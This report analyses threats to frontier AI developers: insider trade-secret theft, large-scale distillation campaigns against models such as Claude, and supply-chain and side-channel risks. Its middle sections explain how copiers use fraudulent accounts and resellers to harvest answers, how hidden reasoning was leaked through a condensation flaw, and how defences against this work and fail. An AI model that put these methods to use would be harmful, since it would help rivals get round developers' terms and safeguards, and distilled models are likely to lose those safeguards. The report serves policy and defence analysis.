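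On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, which MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s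 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Prosecutors had the files, the investor pitches and the talent-plan application, but could not prove that Ding meant to help a state when he took the files. Talent plans make such intent especially hard to prove. If a government rewards anyone who arrives with useful knowledge, people may steal on their own initiative, and investigators will have no instructions or advance payment to find.

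The sanctions rest on the State Department's determination that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets. That does not show that Beijing was behind the theft. The acquittal means that the evidence did not meet the standard of a criminal court, which is higher than the one intelligence analysts use. It does not prove that China's government had no interest in the material.

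The case is also a poor guide to what a professional spy could do. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Ding copied documents for about eleven months at one of the world's largest technology companies. Someone with training could have taken fewer, better documents and not told investors about it.

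Public cases may exaggerate China's share of such thefts, because prosecutors may be more likely to bring cases that involve China. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Judge Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

### Other insiders and job-changers

Proving who benefited from a theft can be just as hard when both companies are American. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok before leaving. As a precaution, a judge barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while the case proceeded, but did not find that he had stolen the files.

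The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged enough about what OpenAI had done. The prosecutors in Ding's case had also given much more detail about the person who took the files than about the organisation that might have wanted them.

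In February 2026, a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers on charges of stealing trade secrets about mobile processors from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. Prosecutors say one engineer photographed a work computer's screen about two dozen times the night before a trip there. An indictment is only an accusation, but the alleged method shows why monitoring file transfers isn't enough, since a phone's camera leaves no record on the company's network.

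Peter Williams, by contrast, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight components of hacking tools from Trenchant, where he was a manager, and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, makes these tools for the United States and its allies. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. On the same day the State Department sanctioned the broker, known as Operation Zero, in the first use of the law that it later applied to Ding's company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

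Trenchant does not develop AI, and it worked under much tighter security than most AI developers do. Its case suggests that vetting and secrecy rules alone won't stop a trusted employee who wants money. It also shows that a market already exists for compact technical secrets. An insider at an AI company might be able to sell a valuable method through a broker without dealing with a foreign government.

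### Hiring and publication

A rival can learn a lot without anyone breaking the law. California, home to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, enforces almost no contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Engineers who move cannot legally take documents or disclose trade secrets, but they bring their skill and their sense of which approaches are worth trying. An engineer who knows that an expensive experiment failed can keep the new employer from repeating it, and it would be very hard to prove in court where that judgement came from.

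AI companies pay heavily for leading researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, RAND defines a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency as having a total budget of up to $10 million. Few spies could outbid a rich competitor for a star researcher, so a state may do better to approach less prominent employees or help its own companies hire openly.

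The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they feared these people would reveal confidential information.

Researchers have also openly published some of the field's most valuable methods. Google employees introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper, and that year researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train a model on human preferences. Leading American developers have since become more guarded. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and training compute. Such secrecy protects only the details, because competitors can still learn from a new product that an approach works and is worth pursuing.

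American engineers can now also learn methods from Chinese publications. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published detailed technical reports on its V3 and R1 models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that these models were competitive with leading American ones on several tests, after training with about a tenth of the compute. They attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation between models.

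DeepSeek's success depended more on chips than it may seem. Its widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Even so, a rival that catches up quickly may have invented what it needed or read about it, so a shrinking lead is weak evidence of theft.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

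AI research can also produce a result that a state would want more than any training method. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the announcement. They did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods.

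The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard commonly used in online finance.

Intelligence agencies normally classify this kind of discovery because its value to them depends on their targets not knowing about it. What a thief would gain depends on details that the companies have not released, especially how much computing an attack takes and whether it works on messages recorded earlier. If it works on recorded messages, a state that has been storing encrypted traffic could read old secrets even after everyone has switched to new standards. Otherwise, the finding loses its value as organisations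 switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch in the first half of 2027, so a thief would have at least some months to use it.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others with models of similar ability may be able to do the same. The method now called RSA was also discovered twice. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised it in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three academics had worked it out independently and published it by 1978. The December announcement may shorten the search for weaknesses, because rivals can learn from it that they exist, that AI can find them and which standards to ignore.

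Until then, the companies have to protect the result in every form, including the models' working, the researchers' notes and the memories of everyone involved. Yet according to ratings that the Financial Times had reported a day earlier, neither company's defences can reliably stop an intelligence agency. Someone who stole a model's weights and had enough compute could also try to recover the result by setting the model the same problem again, without seeing the researchers' notes.

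## Copying a model's abilities by questioning it

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or methods. Frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

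### How distillation works

Researchers call the model being questioned the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. The copier starts by writing prompts, usually about a few skills it wants, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. Next it filters the answers, and for mathematics and code, a program can remove the wrong ones. Then it trains the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time.

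Distillation originally required the student model to learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the one token it chose. *SODA* (2026), a paper on this kind of copying, explains that companies selling access to models like GPT-5 or Claude (Anthropic's family of models) give customers only the text. An outside copier therefore has less information to learn from than the owner or a thief who has the weights.

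Copiers can also use the teacher model in other ways. Anthropic reported that some had Claude grade answers to guide another model's training, and that some collected tasks for their own models to practise on.

Copying text is rarely the last step in training a student model. The student can then practise through reinforcement learning, in which it tries each problem many times and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reward. A student that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving it at least once in *k* attempts. With a hundred attempts, that chance is about 1 per cent if *p* is one in ten thousand, but 63 per cent if *p* is one in a hundred. Even a poor imitation of the teacher can therefore succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

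In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by training small models with distillation, with reinforcement learning, or with one followed by the other. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. The researchers had the resources to test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

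### What a student learns

Students learn easy skills much faster than hard ones. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on reasoning from commercial frontier models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it rose from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. A larger student would probably have learned more, so these scores are a poor guide to what a company with thousands of chips could achieve.

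Test scores can also overstate what a student has learned. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that when teachers had trained on the questions of a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, their students also scored higher on it, even though the students had never seen the questions. If a frontier model has trained on test questions from the internet, a rival model distilled from it may seem closer to the frontier than it is.

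In the same experiments, a hidden habit of refusing certain requests passed only weakly to the student model through the teacher's text, but much more strongly when the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers had planted this habit, so it may not behave like ordinary safety training. Still, the weak transfer through text fits Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

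A student model trained on a teacher model's text doesn't become a duplicate of the teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation made students' answers closer in meaning to the teacher's answers and harder to distinguish from them, though some differences remained. In an April 2026 White House memorandum about real copying campaigns, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

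### What the answers cost

In late 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. At those prices, a billion tokens cost between $10,000 and $25,000. The higher figure is about 0.01% of $200 million, which is at the low end of what it costs to build a frontier model.

A serious campaign needs far more than a billion tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, roughly estimated that two Chinese companies had drawn 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. The estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange. At the prices above, that many tokens would cost between $1.5 million and $10 million, or at most 5 per cent of the $200 million. The companies may have paid less, because resellers offer access at a fraction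 of the official price.

To build a frontier model, the copier must also pay for pre-training, reinforcement learning and engineers. Copying mostly saves the cost of good examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that Western developers pay billions of dollars to firms that hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire their own experts, but buying answers from a model is much cheaper.

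### What developers and agencies reported

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed counts, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence, partly from internet addresses and from details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

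In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of running a larger campaign of nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

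Other developers have published less. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models.

The American government's fullest account came on 8 September 2026, in the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names six companies.

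| Company | What the agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since at least late 2024, to train R1 and V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | A campaign since at least mid-2025, with GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for programming and customer service | Nearly 29 million |
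| MiniMax | Distillation of reasoning and programming skills in late 2025, for M2 | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Distillation of Claude and GPT models from late 2025 to early 2026, for Step 4 | None published |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | None published |

The agencies also describe a grey market in which resellers, known as "transfer stations", give customers in China access to American models. Anthropic does not sell Claude there. Resellers spread their customers' requests over many accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. The agencies say Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

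The judgement that Beijing was likely aware of all this is modest, since by September 2026 any official who followed the news would have known of Anthropic's accusations. Awareness alone is weak evidence of the government's role, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction.

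The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of tokens a company collects doesn't show how much those tokens improved its models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies could easily do.

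### Checking the advisory's dates

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve American models came out.

| Source model listed for DeepSeek | Public release | Available before R1? | Released by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
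| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI product. They may be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

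So at least eight of the twelve could not have been used to train the original R1, and three did not exist during the period the advisory gives. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, which would explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 by the end of the year. The May version of R1 could have been trained on output from Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5. But the agencies describe R1 as a model released in early 2025, and the later versions don't explain how DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 by the middle of that year. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies wrote or the list is wrong.

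The mistake matters because R1's release in January 2025 persuaded many people that China had nearly caught up. The advisory lists no reasoning model that was on sale before then. The obvious candidate for the source of R1's reasoning is OpenAI's o1, which was available in preview from September 2024, and OpenAI did accuse DeepSeek of obtaining its hidden reasoning. The advisory may leave out evidence that the agencies want to keep secret, but its list does not show that R1's reasoning came from an American model.

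Other entries have similar problems. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim could only be true of a later version of M2. They also list GPT-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot. OpenAI had published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so it is a poor example of extracting restricted abilities.

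The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and switched it off on 12 June after the American licensing order. Moonshot released K3 in July. Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because there was so little time. But MiniMax's one-day switch shows that a company can start collecting data from a new model almost immediately, and Moonshot could have added some late in training. Moonshot plausibly collected data from Fable 5, but it is much less likely that K3 owes most of its ability to that data.

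The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's best-known figure, its estimate that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, as misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek based the estimate on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, and had already acknowledged in its report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. For distilled data to double the figure at late-2025 prices, DeepSeek would have had to buy between 224 and 560 billion output tokens. On Lambert's assumptions, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would come to less than 4 billion tokens and would have cost under $100,000. Distilled data could have been worth far more to DeepSeek than its price. In dollars, however, the $5.6 million figure misleads mainly because it omits the company's far larger spending on hardware.

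These faults don't refute the accusation as a whole. Anthropic's February evidence is more specific about who sent the requests, and several Chinese companies almost certainly distilled American models on a large scale. The advisory is much weaker evidence about which Chinese models benefited, and by how much.

### Replies, and doubts about how much distillation explains

China's embassy in Washington called the American complaints an attack on the country's progress in AI. According to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed that progress to self-reliance. Neither reply addressed the account data. Alibaba declined to comment on Anthropic's letter in June. DeepSeek's researchers had denied an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published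 their R1 paper in September 2025. They said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that may have contained AI-written text.

Some Western researchers also think the importance of distillation has been overstated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese developers use it mostly to give a model a start, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek had shown that it could skip this first step by training one version of R1 to reason with reinforcement learning alone. Microsoft AI (2026) reported doing the same with MAI-Thinking-1, which had "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". According to the essay, Microsoft probably did not remove every reasoning trace, since the internet is now full of them.

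Lambert thought that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the larger volumes attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve theirs. Even that data is hard to use, because the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and training on answers from the wrong teacher can make a student model worse.

Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both work on models that learn from other models' outputs, so they have a reason to defend the practice. Anthropic has reasons to stress distillation, because it competes with these companies and cites it in arguing for export controls on chips. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues partly support both sides, because distillation helped even when reinforcement learning followed it, but reinforcement learning did more on its own.

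A successful crackdown would provide better evidence. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that independent laboratories would suffer more than large technology companies that have their own data. Even if the gap between Chinese and American models widens, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from blocked accounts, because export controls on chips are also holding Chinese developers back.

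### Espionage, breach of contract or competition

Companies that open false accounts to get round a ban break the terms of use and may commit fraud. It is less clear whether they also steal trade secrets. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a developer sells its model's ordinary answers to anyone who pays. But the developer withholds the model's hidden reasoning, so tricking the system into revealing it is much closer to what Linwei Ding did at Google.

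Copyright is also an awkward basis for a complaint. American law generally does not protect machine-written text that has no human author. AI developers are also defending themselves against artists, writers and news organisations that accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

Some cross-border distillation is clearly legal. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If the accusations against Moonshot are true, some of what Inkling learned may have originally come from American models.

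"Espionage" would fit a campaign that a government directed, or one that took what the developer had tried to keep secret. Most of the reported activity looks more like a commercial rival breaking a contract on a very large scale. It could still harm the United States, and a contract is of little use against a company in another country's courts. Export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation as of June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*. American officials have therefore turned to sanctions. Two senators planned a measure against Chinese firms that improperly use the outputs of American models, and in September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft".

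### Defences and their cost to honest users

Developers try to detect copying, make answers less useful for training, and hide the model's reasoning. All three measures also affect legitimate customers.

Copiers are hard to detect because their requests for worked solutions look much like those of honest customers. Developers have to find patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. When copiers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than copiers. In an invented example, a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags about 24,750 copiers and nearly 100,000 honest customers.

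A false alarm matters more if the customer never hears about it. The agencies advise developers to weaken their answers to suspected copiers without telling them, for example by making the reasoning shallower. Open warnings would help copiers find a way round. But SecureWorld points out that any company that uses a model heavily may now wonder whether it is getting worse answers than it paid for.

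Altering the answers given to every user avoids having to identify suspects, but it also makes the answers worse for legitimate users. One well-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from its answers. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at settings that cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. Students trained on the altered answers did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. The harshest setting did lasting damage, mostly because it had made the teacher itself perform badly. The researchers thought that even a 10 per cent loss of accuracy would probably deter a developer from using the method.

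Gentler methods may give little protection. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that one such method preserved the teacher's ability but reduced students' performance by only 4.38 per cent. Hartman and Choraria (2026) observe in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that altered reasoning can also contain visible flaws, such as repeated phrases, which put users off and help copiers discard the spoiled examples. They propose removing key steps that the rest of the text makes redundant, and report that this hindered students without hurting the teacher. It is unclear whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues say earlier studies of such defences left out.

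Some defences also slow the service down. Allouah and colleagues found that the strongest existing method took 2.9 times as long to generate answers on GSM8K, while their own method took 1.6 times as long. When they let the copier give more weight to the most useful answers, the student models' accuracy rose by roughly half, so the existing method lost much of its apparent advantage.

Most leading developers, including Anthropic, now show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. This makes it harder for users to see how a model reached its answer, but it also prevents some accidental leaks of passwords. Summaries may do little to stop copying. Javaheri and colleagues trained small "student" models on the public output of three commercial models. For the two commercial models whose full reasoning they could also obtain, these students did about as well after reinforcement learning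 as students trained on the full reasoning.

Hidden reasoning can also leak. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI condensed long conversations, which had let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the flaw could have made distillation cheaper. If summaries work nearly as well for frontier models as they did for small ones, such a flaw saves the copier some work but adds little to what it can learn.

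Blocking a whole subject works better. Anthropic stops Fable 5 from answering many cybersecurity questions, and according to Javaheri and colleagues, this reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to distil the model's hacking skills. The block also keeps security staff from getting answers to legitimate questions. Anthropic can accept that loss for a few dangerous subjects, but not for programming, which is one of the main things its customers pay for.

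### Why earlier weapons were not open to this

Governments exported aircraft and missiles, often in weaker versions, but they chose the buyers, and none sold its rivals millions of sessions with a working secret weapon. A rival that captured an aircraft or missile could take it apart or test it a few times, but it couldn't record millions of examples of the weapon working correctly and use them to train its own.

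The Enigma cipher machine is perhaps the nearest precedent. Its German manufacturer sold a commercial version in the 1920s, and Polish and British codebreakers obtained copies. They learned the general principle from these, but the German army's machine had different wiring and an added plugboard. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out that wiring in 1932 with the help of documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. The army could keep its version off the market because it didn't need sales to fund the machine.

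AI developers depend on sales. They could keep their best models for internal use, or offer them only inside their own products, where copying might be easier to control. But Lambert doesn't expect any leading laboratory to stop selling direct access to its models soon, because competitors would take its customers.

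## Access through chips, data centres and service providers

A frontier developer depends on other companies for most of what its models run on. American firms design most of the chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and suppliers across Asia assemble servers and build power and cooling equipment. Cloud companies own many of the data centres, and users may reach the finished model through two or three more firms. A spy who gains access to any of these companies may get at things the developer itself guards well.

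| Step | Who does the work | What someone with access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and other American firms; Huawei in China | Copy designs, or hide a weakness in every chip |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC in Taiwan; South Korean memory makers | Copy manufacturing methods, or count a customer's orders |
| Firmware (a device's built-in software) | Chipmakers and specialist suppliers | Control a server from beneath its owner's security software |
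| Server assembly and shipping | Mostly Asian manufacturers | Add or swap a component |
| Power and cooling | Equipment makers, many of them Chinese | Shut a site down, or learn how hard it is working |
| Cloud hosting | Large cloud companies and smaller chip-rental firms | Reach weights and customer data on the host's machines |
| Contracting | Data labellers, maintenance and security staff | Obtain passwords, enter buildings or use unreleased models |
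| Model hosting and resale | Firms that run or pass on other companies' models | Read questions and answers, or change the answers |

An intruder near the start of the supply chain could affect the most machines, because one altered design goes into every chip made from it. But the intruder would still have to get data from those chips out of a guarded building, whereas a company that resells access to AI models can read its customers' questions from the start.

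### Foreign parts in American data centres

Harris and Harris (2025) set out the American concern about foreign components in *America's Superintelligence Project*, after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. They run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier studied AI risks for the State Department.

One of Harris and Harris's main examples is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main circuit board. It monitors temperature, voltage and memory errors, and keeps running when the server is off. It can also read the firmware that starts the machine, so an intruder who controls it is very hard to detect. Aspeed, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 per cent of the world's supply of these controllers, and Harris and Harris expect Chinese intelligence to target it.

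They offer no public evidence that anyone has compromised Aspeed, but attackers do exploit flaws in these controllers. In June 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added one such flaw to its list of those under active attack. The faulty software came from AMI, an American company, so buying only from American suppliers would not have avoided the flaw.

Harris and Harris also report that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, and that some Chinese transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics. Public evidence of the back doors is thin. In 2019 the American government seized a Chinese transformer in Houston and sent it to a national laboratory, but it has not published the results. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards is also unproven. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and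 nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

Older cases, including American ones, provide better evidence of tampering. In 1984 American technicians found Soviet bugs in 16 typewriters used by diplomats in Moscow. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed NSA staff opening parcels of Cisco network equipment to install their own devices before delivery.

Data centre buildings are exposed too. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre, which they valued at $2 billion, with former special-forces soldiers. One of the soldiers estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security head thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris withheld the method, so outsiders can't check the estimate. They say cheap modifications would block the simplest version of the attack.

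Specialists disagree about how much of the supply chain a country has to control. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guarantee was full control, from mining the minerals to installing every part. Harris and Harris also mention a possible alternative: devices and protocols that let a user compute safely on hardware that someone may have tampered with.

Their broadest claim is that all the leading American developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They base this largely on unnamed insiders and blacked out many details elsewhere in the document, so readers have little means of testing it. The claim could be true even though no theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, since a spy might take other things or escape notice.

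### Signals that leak from hardware

Electronic equipment uses different amounts of power for different calculations, and it emits heat, sound, vibration and faint radio waves. By measuring these, a spy can sometimes work out the information inside, a route known as a side channel. American engineers came across the problem in 1943, when Bell Laboratories noticed that electrical noise from an encryption machine revealed the messages typed into it.

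It is disputed whether anyone could steal a whole model by reading a machine's emissions. Suppose a spy could read 1,000 bits a second, a rate chosen only for illustration. Reading a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, but reading a 2-terabyte weights file would take roughly 500 years. A spy would therefore do better to collect a key and use it to unlock weights copied by another route.

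Harris and Harris acknowledge this argument but think it plausible that some states can extract weights directly under certain conditions. Most of their reasons are blacked out, but they describe a demonstration in which hackers reconstructed a small model's architecture from the power consumption of its hardware. An architecture contains far less information than a set of weights, so the demonstration doesn't settle whether states can extract weights directly.

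Cruder measurements are also useful. A power company's employee could see from a site's electricity use when a large training run starts and stops, and satellites can detect some of the heat the site gives off.

### Theft from chipmakers

A rival that can't buy good chips may try to steal the knowledge needed to make them. Courts have dealt with several such cases, mostly involving employees who changed jobs.

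TSMC sued SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in a federal court in California in 2003. As Harris and Harris recount, TSMC alleged that SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, and other former TSMC staff had taken its secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC later sued again, and a California jury found against SMIC in 2009. SMIC settled by giving TSMC another $200 million and a stake in SMIC.

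In another case, engineers at the Taiwanese operations of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, took its secrets to UMC. UMC, a Taiwanese company, was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed firm. UMC pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua for lack of proof. As in Linwei Ding's case, prosecutors could show the theft but not the guilt of the alleged Chinese beneficiary.

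In February 2025 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. That July a Dutch court gave a Russian engineer three years for sending Russia confidential chipmaking information from companies including ASML.

Some suspected theft of chip secrets would benefit companies outside China. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC's newest manufacturing process. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier.

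### China's reliance on American chips

Chinese developers have trained many of their leading models on Nvidia chips, which they have no practical way to check fully. A modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and runs firmware from its maker, so the buyer has to trust that nobody has added a way to track the chip or turn it off.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The US government had lifted a ban on selling the chip to China about two weeks earlier. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely. The regulators' statement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained this technology. A summons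 is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers", since anyone who found it could use it. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993 with a back door for the government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip.

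China has historical reasons to be suspicious, even without proof about the H20. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. China and the Soviet Union avoided the machines.

### The dispute over location checks

American lawmakers want to know where exported chips end up. Two members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department's options would include site inspections and electronic checks. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill specifies only "periodic" inspections, so a smuggler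 with enough warning could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

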